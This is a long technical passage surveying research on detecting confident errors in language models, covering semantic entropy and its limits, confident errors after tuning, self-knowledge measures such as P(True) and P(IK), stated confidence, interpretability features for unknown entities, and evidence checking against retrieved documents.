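How much agreement reveals about truth depends on how often the model's wrong answers are stable too. If $U$ means that all samples agree, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{right} \mid U) = \frac{P(U \mid \text{right})\,P(\text{right})}{P(U \mid \text{right})\,P(\text{right}) + P(U \mid \text{wrong})\,P(\text{wrong})}.$$

Suppose a model answers 200 questions and gets half of them right. Its samples all agree on 90 of the 100 right answers and 30 of the 100 wrong ones. A filter that accepts only unanimous answers would accept 120, and a quarter of those would be wrong. More sampling does little to catch errors that the model repeats almost every time. If the model learned the wrong date, 1847, from an old guidebook, a hundred runs may all give that date because they use the same weights.

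Real models come close to these invented numbers. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested two tuned models on trivia and on a Chinese set of short factual questions. When all samples agreed, Qwen3-8B was wrong on 25% of the trivia questions and 44% of the Chinese ones. For ERNIE-21B-A3B, the shares were 14% and 23%. An operator who wants a risk of 5% can't reach it by tightening the threshold, because these answers already have the lowest possible semantic entropy.

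### Confident errors before and after tuning

Developers first train a base model to continue text, then tune it to follow instructions and to write replies that people prefer. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models with their tuned versions on 22,267 questions, 12,509 from PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, and 9,758 from TriviaQA. Each model gave its most probable answer. They measured confidence by the geometric mean of the token probabilities,

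$$\bar{p} = \Bigl(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t\Bigr)^{1/T},$$

and called an error confident if $\bar{p}$ was at least 0.95. A date written in two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 would score 0.67, well below that line.

The table gives their counts of confident errors. The last two columns, calculated from their counts, give the share of confident answers that were wrong.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Increase | Share wrong, base | Share wrong, tuned |
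|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14.1× | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35.4× | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 15.7× | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 10.0× | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 19.8× | 3.7% | 23.5% |

If a gate passed every answer with confidence above 0.95, the share of passed answers that are wrong would rise from about 3% to between 11% and 26%. This rise is smaller than the 10 to 35 times increase in confident errors because the tuned models also gave 1.7 to 3.6 times as many confident right answers. Two human annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed 493 as false.

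Part of the increase comes from the prompt. The base models' prompts included a few sample questions with answers, while the tuned models received the question in their usual chat format. When Huang and colleagues removed the chat format for three of the tuned models, they still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base versions. The exact multiple is uncertain because the paper's counts for the same model differ between tables. For Qwen3-8B, the increase is 35-fold in one table and 10-fold in another.

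A separate comparison followed Tulu 3, a tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B whose developers published the model after each stage of training. The base model made 63 confident errors. Training on example replies raised the number to 258, training on human preferences to 621, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers to 852. Answers stayed about three tokens long, so a change in length can't explain the rise.

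### Why semantic entropy scores 0.79 in one study and 0.51 in another

Huang and colleagues then drew ten more answers, at a temperature of 0.7, to the questions that had produced confident errors. They report that 68.4% of the errors persisted, which their appendix gives as the figure for Mistral-7B, alongside 72.3% for Qwen3-8B. At temperature 1, the setting in the 2024 experiment, only 44% and 50% persisted, respectively, but agreement among the answers was hardly any better at identifying the errors.

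They also report that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on tuned ones. This seems to contradict Farquhar and colleagues, whose average of 0.79 came from tuned chat models. It also seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found that 85% of the answers that a semantic-entropy gate withheld on tuned models were wrong.

The studies score different sets of answers. Farquhar and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues scored all answers, including the low-confidence ones that sampling catches easily. Huang and colleagues give the 0.51 in a passage about confident errors, and their detailed tables put agreement near chance only among answers with $\bar{p}$ of at least 0.95. In that range, agreement scored 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B, on 500 confident errors and 500 confident right answers per model. No table supports the 0.78 for base models, which made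 at most 104 confident errors each, so that figure may well cover a wider set of answers. The fall from 0.78 to 0.51 is therefore poor evidence of how much tuning harms semantic entropy.

Ma and colleagues provide the cleanest test, because they scored the same tuned models on all questions and on only those where every sample agreed. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.77 on all questions. On the unanimous ones it had exactly 0.50, because every answer necessarily has the same score. The invented model with 200 answers shows how both results can be true. Of its 10,000 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, 6,300 match a right answer whose samples all agreed with a wrong answer whose samples differed, and 3,400 are ties, which count half. Its AUROC is 0.80, yet a quarter of its unanimous answers are wrong.

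The kind of question also matters, because the errors a model is most likely to repeat are misconceptions that many people have written down. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) tested semantic entropy on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions. Semantic entropy scored only 0.51 for a tuned model, without any selection for high confidence.

Liu also compared base and tuned models by agreement instead of token probability. All ten samples agreed on 1.0% of the questions for the base version of Qwen3-14B and on 28.5% for the tuned version. The share was only 0.5% for the tuned version of Tulu 3, so the effect depends on how developers tune a model. The share of unanimous questions also depends on how answers are grouped. On the full collection of 790 questions, it was 40% when Liu grouped answers by shared word pairs and 79% with embeddings.

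### Scores that still vary when the samples agree

Even when ten runs give the same date, the numbers behind the date may differ from those behind a well-learned fact. A model first computes a raw score, or logit, $z_v$ for every token $v$ it could write, then converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}.$$

This conversion keeps the differences between scores but loses their overall level. With only two candidate tokens, raw scores of 20 and 18 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do scores of 5 and 3. Ma and colleagues argue that the level is informative, because a model tends to produce larger raw scores on material that resembles its training data.

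Their measure, semantic energy, groups $n$ sampled answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, but then averages the negative raw scores of the tokens written. For a group $C$, it is

$$U(C) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{y \in C} \frac{1}{T_y}\sum_{t=1}^{T_y} -z(y_t),$$

where $T_y$ is the number of tokens in answer $y$. Lower energy means more confidence. Over all questions, its AUROC was 0.75 to 0.81, or 0.03 to 0.06 above semantic entropy. On unanimous questions it reached 0.59 to 0.67.

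Ma and colleagues acknowledge the theoretical weakness that the usual training objective does not determine how large the raw scores should be. If their size is informative, that is a by-product of how training starts and of the penalties that keep weights small. The comparison is also easy, since any slightly informative score beats 0.50. Liu got 0.60 on unanimous TruthfulQA questions using token entropy, which needs only one answer.

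Huang and colleagues tested a similar measure, the entropy of the next-token probabilities at the model's final layer. When a model gives one token a probability of 0.96, the entropy is higher if the remaining 0.04 is spread over thousands of tokens than if it all goes to one other token. Among confident answers from tuned models, the scores compared as follows.

| Score | AUROC, Mistral-7B | AUROC, Qwen3-8B |
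|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.535 | 0.516 |
| Geometric mean of token probabilities | 0.661 | 0.723 |
| Final-layer entropy | 0.686 | 0.732 |

Final-layer entropy clearly beats agreement but barely improves on the plain probability already available to the system. When Huang and colleagues used it to discard the least certain fifth of all confident answers, accuracy on the rest rose from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral-7B and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen3-8B. Plain probability gave the same results, and a perfect ranking would have reached 93% and 92%. A linear classifier trained on hidden states separated right from wrong confident answers better, with an AUROC of about 0.80 in a preference-tuned Mistral-7B, but training it requires answers already marked right or wrong.

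They also tried five fixes at answer time, including voting among samples and asking the model to review its answer. None eliminated more than 8.3% of confident errors while keeping at least 97% of the right answers. Telling Qwen3-8B to reply "I do not know" unless completely confident removed far more of its confident errors, 75%, but also removed 35% of its confident right answers. Many operators would reject that trade, but one who considers a false answer much worse than a missing one might accept it. The same instruction removed only 8% of Mistral-7B's errors.

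Some confident errors persist even when the model is given the correct answer. Huang and colleagues took 1,404 questions that Mistral-7B had confidently answered wrong and gave it passages or database entries containing the correct facts. It still answered 32% of the questions wrong.

### Rewording the question

Repeated sampling changes only the random seed, so it may miss an answer that the model would give if the question were reworded. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using up to 30 paraphrases of each question along with different instructions and sampling settings.

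Kim and colleagues call an error a "confabulation" if no variant of the question corrects it and the model never expresses uncertainty. They call an error that some variant corrects a "semantic illusion". Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense, for an answer that changes from run to run, although Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. A confabulation in Kim and colleagues' sense is not quite the same as a repeated error, because the wrong answers may differ from one another. A model that answers 1847, 1891 and 1902 but never the correct answer, 1874, confabulates in both senses, and semantic entropy would flag it.

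With ten variants per question, the model corrected 62% of its wrong answers in at least one variant. Another 36% stayed wrong in every variant with no expressed uncertainty, and in the remaining 2% the model expressed uncertainty at least once. Kim and colleagues then added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. The share that stayed wrong with no expressed uncertainty fell from 36% to 4%, while the share with some expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. Many seemingly persistent errors therefore depend on prompts that require an answer.

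A gate could not repair the full 62%, because Kim and colleagues knew the right answers and counted an error as correctable if even one paraphrase succeeded. For a typical correctable question, only 17% of Gemma's answers and 13% of Llama's were right across the 30 paraphrases, so a majority vote would usually still choose a wrong answer. Without the right answer, a gate can only detect that the answers vary and withhold them. The labels settle after about ten paraphrases, so this check takes roughly as much computation as semantic entropy. Testing more paraphrases can move an error out of the persistent class but never into it, so the measured share of persistent errors is an upper limit.

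Kim and colleagues also ran seven existing detectors that rely on uncertainty. On average, the detectors missed 34% of the persistent errors and 36% of the correctable ones. They missed 50% of the few errors that persisted even when the model could admit ignorance. Results varied widely between detectors, so these averages are a poor guide to any one of them.

### Comparing different models

A second model trained by another company may not share the first one's mistake. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, used five tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer. Let $s(a,b)$ be the similarity in meaning between two answers, $a$ and $a'$ be answers from the model under test, and $b$ be an answer from another model in the set. They compute

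$$\text{AU} = 1 - \overline{s(a,a')}, \qquad \text{TU} = 1 - \overline{s(a,b)}, \qquad \text{EU} = \text{TU} - \text{AU},$$

where the bars denote averages. AU measures the model's disagreement with itself, TU its disagreement with the others, and EU the part of TU that its own variation does not explain. If one model always writes 1847, its AU is 0. If its answers have an average similarity of 0.3 to those of the other models, TU and EU are both 0.7, and a gate can withhold the date.

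Wrong answers had higher EU than right ones, and the gap was largest among answers with low AU, where self-agreement fails to reveal errors. The gap was still clear in the 5% of cases where the model agreed with itself most. Across ten tasks, TU ranked answers better than AU and gave better results when the system abstained on uncertain cases. This took two answers from each of five models, the same number of samples as ten answers from one model, although the operator has to run all five. The method worked best on tasks with a single correct answer, such as factual questions and translation. On open tasks, models can differ without any of them being wrong.

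Of the repairs that need no retraining, this one addresses repeated errors most directly because it uses evidence from outside the model that made the error. But it requires models of similar ability that make different mistakes. Hamidieh and colleagues note that models like these probably trained on overlapping data. If all five learned from the same guidebook, all five may answer 1847, in which case both AU and TU will be 0.

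### Limiting confidence during training

Huang and colleagues also tried to prevent confident errors at the stage where they saw them multiply. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. Let $\Delta$ be how much more strongly the model favours the preferred reply than it did before this training. The loss for a pair and its slope are

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta),$$

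where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The slope is never zero, so training always rewards a wider margin. If the replies concern a fact that the model never learned, this can make it more confident without making it better informed.

Their version replaces $\beta\Delta$ with the smaller of $\beta\Delta$ and a cap:

$$M_{\max} = M_0 \exp\!\left(-\gamma\,\frac{H}{\ln |V|}\right).$$

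Here $H$ is the entropy of the original model's first token, $|V|$ is the number of tokens in its vocabulary, and $M_0$ and $\gamma$ are constants. The cap is lower when the original model was less certain. Once the margin reaches the cap, the slope becomes zero and the pair stops pushing the model towards greater confidence.

On Mistral-7B, the cap cut confident errors by 2.4% compared with ordinary DPO after one pass through the training data, and by 35.3% after eight. The larger figure mostly reflects new errors that the cap prevented. The model made 1,615 confident errors before either kind of training. After eight passes, ordinary DPO had raised the count to 2,409, while the capped version had lowered it by only about 3%, to 1,559. Accuracy stayed at 47.6% with the cap but fell to 43.8% with ordinary DPO.

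The effect on detection may matter more for a gate. Among confident answers, agreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.51 after ordinary DPO and 0.66 after the capped version. The AUROC of final-layer entropy rose from 0.62 to 0.78. These results come from Mistral-7B. Qwen3-8B, whose margins did not grow under ordinary DPO, gained nothing from the cap.

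## What a model can tell about its own knowledge

Training that limits confidence still leaves many confident errors, and a gate that compares samples will pass most of them. A gate can instead check for signs that the model does not know the answer. A model has self-knowledge in this sense to the extent that some signal from it predicts whether its answers are right, which doesn't require inner awareness. A stricter definition also requires the signal to predict this better than an outsider could from the question.

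The software can get such a signal for the Tarn Head question in three ways. It can show the model the answer 1847 and ask whether it is true. It can ask, before the model answers, whether the model will get the date right. Or it can have the model state its confidence in words, as in "1847, 70% sure".

### Judging a proposed answer

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced P(True), the probability a model assigns to a proposed answer being correct. They showed the model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False", and measured the probability of option A. Their four models had 800 million to 52 billion parameters and had not been tuned on human preferences. The tasks were trivia, arithmetic, school maths problems, Python programming and LAMBADA, in which the model supplies the last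 word of a passage.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tests models by asking whether a proposed answer is true or false. This format was chosen after large models proved well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, but much less so when "none of the above" replaced one of the options. The models used that option too rarely, and their accuracy dropped as well. A model can pick the best of several listed answers just by comparing them, but to choose "none of the above" it has to judge each answer by itself.

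Models were worse at judging their own answers than those of smaller models, plausibly because the mistakes a model makes are the ones it is likely to judge correct. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed close to 50% for typical answers. Twenty examples made it reasonably well calibrated but did less to improve how well it ranked right answers above wrong ones.

Showing the model some of its other answers also helped. In one example, the question is who the third president of the United States was. The prompt lists five "brainstormed ideas" (Thomas Jefferson twice, and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each), then asks whether James Monroe is correct. This version of P(True) can use agreement between samples as well as what the model has learned. It clearly improved results on short answers but made less difference for programs and worked maths solutions.

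Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than answers in general, and the gap grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues infer that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them. Later comparisons with semantic entropy are mixed, as the earlier sections describe, but P(True) has done well in larger models and takes far less compute. Its calibration has been less reliable. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested it on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.81 for answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 0.71 for answers from Gemma 3 27B, but its expected calibration error was about 0.2 for both.

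### Predicting success before answering

P(IK) is the probability a model gives to "I know", meaning that it would answer the question correctly, before any answer is proposed. To train it, Kadavath and colleagues added an output head, a small extra layer that turns the hidden state at the last token of the question into a probability. They drew 30 answers to each training question at temperature 1 and marked each one right or wrong. They then trained the head and the rest of the model together to predict the results. For a question with $k$ right answers out of 30, the average loss for a prediction $p$ is

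$$\mathcal{L}(p) = -\frac{k}{30}\ln p - \left(1-\frac{k}{30}\right)\ln(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = k/30$. If 12 of the 30 answers to the Tarn Head question give 1874, the target is 0.4. If all 30 give 1847, the target is 0, although an agreement gate would pass them. P(IK) can therefore learn to flag repeated errors, but only from training questions with known answers.

The table gives results for the 52-billion-parameter model, trained either on trivia alone or on trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the model gets more than half of its samples right and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25.

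| Test questions | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| School maths (in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

P(IK) worked well on the kind of question it was trained on, but its probabilities were often badly wrong on new kinds. After training on trivia alone, it ranked arithmetic questions very well by whether the model could answer them, but its Brier score was not much better than that of always predicting 50%. On LAMBADA, it gave low probabilities to nearly everything and did far worse than always predicting 50%. An operator who set a threshold using trivia would have withheld most of the LAMBADA answers, including the right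 ones.

Kadavath and colleagues trained the model to predict P(IK) from bare questions only, but its predictions also depended on other information in the prompt. For a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. Across the trivia questions, relevant articles raised the average P(IK), and short articles raised it more than long ones, probably because the answer is easier to find in a short article.

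Hints for school maths problems had a similar effect. P(IK) rose as the prompt revealed more of a correct solution, and fell when the hint belonged to a different problem. Hints that led to a wrong answer also raised it, but less than correct ones did. A misleading document could therefore make a system more confident if it relies on P(IK) after retrieval.

### Is it self-knowledge or just difficulty?

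A high P(IK) may mean only that a question is easy. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, suggested the example of naming a composite number between 1 and 100, which a model picking numbers at random would get right about three times in four. A model could similarly learn that questions about capital cities are easier than questions about minor lighthouses, without any access to its own knowledge.

P(IK) is still useful despite this objection, because a gate can use an estimate of difficulty. But such an estimate will fail when a model has a gap that other models don't, or can answer an obscure question. And if P(IK) measures only difficulty, another model could estimate it just as well.

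To test this, Kadavath and colleagues used two 12-billion-parameter models with the same design but different training data. Model A trained on four copies of a high-quality dataset, and model B on one copy mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. On the trivia test, A alone was right on 650 questions and B alone on 826. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, both models should give higher scores to the same group of questions.

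| Which model was right | Average P(IK) from A | Average P(IK) from B |
|---|---|---|
| Only A | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| Only B | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher scores to the questions that it alone got right, so the scores partly reflect what that particular model knows. But the difference was only about 6 percentage points, and the average score on those questions was still below 0.5.

They also trained each model to predict the other's results. For B's results, the predictor trained from B had an AUROC of 0.872 and the one trained from A had 0.846. For A's results, both predictors had an AUROC of 0.863.

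Xiao and colleagues found no such advantage in larger models. They trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. This is a weak test, because Llama gets about 78% of these exam questions right, so a model that always predicted success would have done about as well. When the models could also see the answer, Qwen predicted Llama's success better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the correct answers.

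They then trained the much smaller Qwen3-8B on graded answers from eight models. It ranked Llama 3 70B's answers better than Llama's own confidence did, with an AUROC 0.265 higher. Since Llama's confidence had no such training, the comparison mainly shows how useful a record of graded answers is. The method suits an operator who can use a model only through a company's service, because the predictor needs only the questions and answers.

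In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) looked for the model-specific part more directly. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some probes read that model's own hidden states, and others read those of a different model given the same question. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B.

Across all the questions, a model's own hidden states did not consistently predict whether it would answer correctly any better than another model's hidden states did. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so signs that one would succeed usually applied to the other too. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, the model's own hidden states gave better predictions for factual questions but not for maths, which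 suggests that success in maths depends mostly on the problem.

Ashuach and colleagues put the factual advantage at about 5% of the distance between the best outside probe and a perfect score. In AUROC, the advantage was only 0.015 to 0.034 when they averaged over layers and included a larger model, Qwen3-32B, among the outside models. On TriviaQA, their figures imply an AUROC of about 0.53 for a probe of Gemma's own hidden states and 0.50 for a probe of the best outside model's. The difficulty objection is therefore mostly right. Models carry some private information about which facts they will recall, but most of what a probe picks up is available to other models too.

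### Confidence stated in words

Many commercial services return neither probabilities nor hidden states, so a gate may have only the model's stated confidence to use. Kadavath and colleagues tried training models to output their chance of success as a percentage, but saw no major gain in early experiments. Current models can do this without special training, and several studies have tested how reliable these percentages are.

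*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) reports a preregistered study of 11 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models were 88% confident on average but right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard tests, such as logic puzzles from law school admissions, and underconfident on easy science questions. People show the same pattern, which arises whenever confidence falls more slowly than accuracy as questions get harder.

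In a test designed to vary only difficulty, models guessed a person's age at death from the person's sex and current age, then gave the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Life tables supply the true probability. For the one-year range, the models' average stated confidence was 34%, but the true probability was 10%. Models trained to reason at length were much better calibrated across all the ranges, with an average error of 0.04 compared with 0.15 for ordinary chat models.

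ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions. These covered physical puzzles, precise calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts the models could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. With four options, someone who guesses at random and always states 25% gets a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the models did worse than this. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best scores, at 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model from the same generation, had the worst, at 0.367.

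A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question had a Brier score of 0.105. The volunteer arguably used confidence better than Gemini 3.1 Pro did, because the Brier score also rewards being right. Gemini answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. The volunteer answered 70.5% correctly and would have scored 0.208 by doing the same with that figure. Varying their confidence cut the volunteer's score by about half and Gemini's by a little over a quarter.

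The same stated confidence can correspond to different accuracy in different models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six models on reading charts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of 98%, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 84%. Claude Fable 5 stated 89% and was right 97% of the time. The test had only 34 underlying questions, in three variants each, so small differences mean little, but a rule that withholds claims below 95% confidence would treat these models very differently.

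Frontier mathematics is an extreme case of predicting success before answering. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. After they removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's average stated chance of success was 62%, or about 54 expected solutions, but it solved nine.

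The model was better at ranking problems by its chance of solving them than at estimating that chance. Its ranking had an AUROC of 0.71. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance of success, and 5 of the other 70. Mathematicians with limited computing time could reasonably start with the problems it rates highest, but most of those attempts would probably fail. The AUROC is uncertain because there were only nine successes. The model also chose the problems, so the results don't show how it would rank problems it judged unlikely to be solved.

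Even ranking answers by confidence can fail on questions about things that don't exist. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, mixed ordinary facts and true but surprising ones, such as the cube-shaped droppings of wombats, with plausible inventions, such as a syndrome with a made-up name. In four families of open models, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.28 to 0.36, well below chance, because the models were most confident about the plausible inventions. A gate that passed the most confident answers first would have passed many inventions. The entropy of the models' token probabilities did much better, with an AUROC of 0.76, although it too was worse than chance for invented citations.

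Mason and Anand argue that no gate that sees only text can solve this problem. Suppose someone asks what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. An honest model should answer with a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$ if the study exists, and abstain with at least that probability if it does not. A model whose behaviour depends only on the question must have the same probabilities of answering and abstaining in both cases. It cannot meet both requirements for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.5, because the two probabilities would add up to at least $2(1-\varepsilon)$, which is more than 1. The proof holds the model fixed while the facts change. If the study exists, however, a real model may have read about it during training, so the result does not rule out useful confidence on facts that leave traces in the training data.

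A probe on a model's hidden states can give better-calibrated probabilities than the ones the model states. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares the two for a model that predicts events. When the model stated a probability of 0.93, it was right 70% of the time, and at 0.75 it was right only 44% of the time. The probe cut the calibration error from 0.093 to 0.044, but it ranked the forecasts no better, with an AUROC of 0.756 compared with 0.758. Its main benefit for a gate is that the probability used as a threshold is closer to the real chance of being right.

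### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Probes show that a model's hidden states contain information about its success, but not whether the model uses that information. To find out, researchers change the hidden states and observe what happens. Many use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that approximates a hidden state $h$ as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j.$$

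Each direction $d_j$ is a feature, $a_j$ is its strength, and $b$ is a constant. Most strengths are zero for any given text, and many features correspond to something a person can recognise. Steering means artificially strengthening a feature by adding a multiple of $d_j$ to the hidden state.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. In the middle layers they found some features that were active almost only on known names and others that were active almost only on unknown ones. The same features separated known from unknown names in all four categories. One feature for unknown names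 was active on a made-up player called Wilson Brown and on *20 Angry Men*, but not on the real film *12 Angry Men*.

These features affect whether the model answers. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the chat version of the smallest Gemma 2 model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown. The features work partly through attention, the process by which a model draws information from earlier words. When the unknown-name feature was strengthened, the parts of the model that normally retrieve facts about a name attended less to that name.

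Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, before any training to decline questions. The later training seems to have reused an existing signal. However, the steering was strong, at about twice the size of the hidden state, and its effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

In 2025 Anthropic reported a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declines to answer by default. Features that promote replies such as "I apologize" are active for almost any request, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologises when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. When researchers artificially strengthened the "known answer" features, the model named a seemingly random sport for Batkin.

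A familiar name does not mean the model knows the fact in question. When asked to name a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the same model named a famous one that he did not write. Its known-name features were weakly active, and suppressing them enough made it decline to answer. Similarly, a model may recognise the name Tarn Head without having learned when the lighthouse opened.

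A feature tied to missing information predicts errors more directly. Ferrando and colleagues found one in a 2-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma. The feature is also active on phrases such as "remains under investigation". Its activation just before the model answered separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73, even though they had excluded every question that the model declined. The model therefore answered even some questions on which the feature was strong.

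### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied why models answer despite such signals. They describe the problem as a failure of control, not of knowledge. Their measure uses the raw scores that a model gives to its possible first tokens. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of tokens that begin a refusal for lack of knowledge, such as "Unsure" or "Insufficient evidence", and let $\mathcal{C}$ contain all the others. The commit-abstain margin for an input $x$ is

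$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in \mathcal{C}} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in \mathcal{A}} z_t(x),$$

where $z_t(x)$ is the raw score of token $t$. A margin of zero or more means that the model leans towards answering, and a negative margin means that it leans towards abstaining. The sign matched what the model went on to do 97.6% of the time.

Ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters were tested on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions had no definite answer, and others came with a passage or set of documents that lacked the information needed. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811, so the models' internal states contain information about whether a question can be answered. But the margin still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

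A model's final hidden state is a sum of contributions from its attention heads, which move information between tokens, and its MLP sublayers, which process each token separately. The margin can therefore be split into one push per component:

$$\Delta(x) = \kappa(x) + \sum_k v_k(x),$$

where $v_k(x)$ is positive if component $k$ pushes towards answering and $\kappa(x)$ covers the remaining terms. To find the components that matter, Nguyen and colleagues gave each one an adjustable gate that could reduce its output. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while a second pressure pushed every gate open or closed. Components whose gates resisted this pressure form the Commit-Abstain Circuit. It contained a median of 5.2% of a model's components.

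The components that promote answering tend to come earlier in the model than those that promote abstention. In one example, the late components pushed towards abstention, but the final margin still favoured answering, at +3.25, and the model answered an unanswerable question. The late components are also weaker. Multiplying the output of the answer-promoting components by 10 almost eliminated mistaken abstentions, but multiplying that of the abstention-promoting components by up to 1,000 did not eliminate mistaken answers.

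A small neural network trained on the pushes of the circuit's components made the right decision about whether to abstain in 81.4% of cases, 12.2 percentage points more than decisions based on the models' own margins. The AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.86. A similar network that used the same number of components from outside the circuit did no better than the margin. But an earlier detector trained on whole hidden states reached 79.2%, so most of the gain is possible without finding the circuit. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of only 0.53 on this task.

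The gain came mainly from answering more of the answerable questions, as the share that the system wrongly declined fell from 32% to 13%. Nguyen and colleagues' accuracy figures fit a test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. If the test was split that way, the system still answered about 25% of the unanswerable questions, down only from about 30%.

This supports a limited version of the idea that models carry a warning and answer anyway. A trained network can recover the warning for some questions, but even that network found no sufficient warning for most of the unanswerable questions that the models answered. The study also leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions, such as 1847 for the Tarn Head lighthouse. The more relevant evidence for those is the classifier from the study of confident errors, which separated right from wrong confident answers fairly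 well.

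## Checking a claim against the documents at hand

Agreement scores and self-knowledge scores come from the model that made the claim. An evidence check compares the claim with text from outside the model, usually passages that the system retrieved for the question. It can catch a repeated error such as 1847 if the passages give the right date, but it will pass the error if the passages contain it.

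### From an answer to a verdict

In an evidence check, the software splits the answer into claims, finds the passages relevant to each claim, tests whether those passages entail it, and then keeps, rewords or removes the claim.

Suppose the system answers, "Tarn Head lighthouse opened in 1874, and its keepers earned £40 a year." The only document is the harbour board's annual report, which gives the wages but not the opening date. If the software tests the whole sentence, it rejects the well-supported wage along with the date. If it splits the sentence first, it removes only the date. Splitting also helps with long answers. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) points out that a checker that gives one score to a whole text can easily miss a single error among correct statements.

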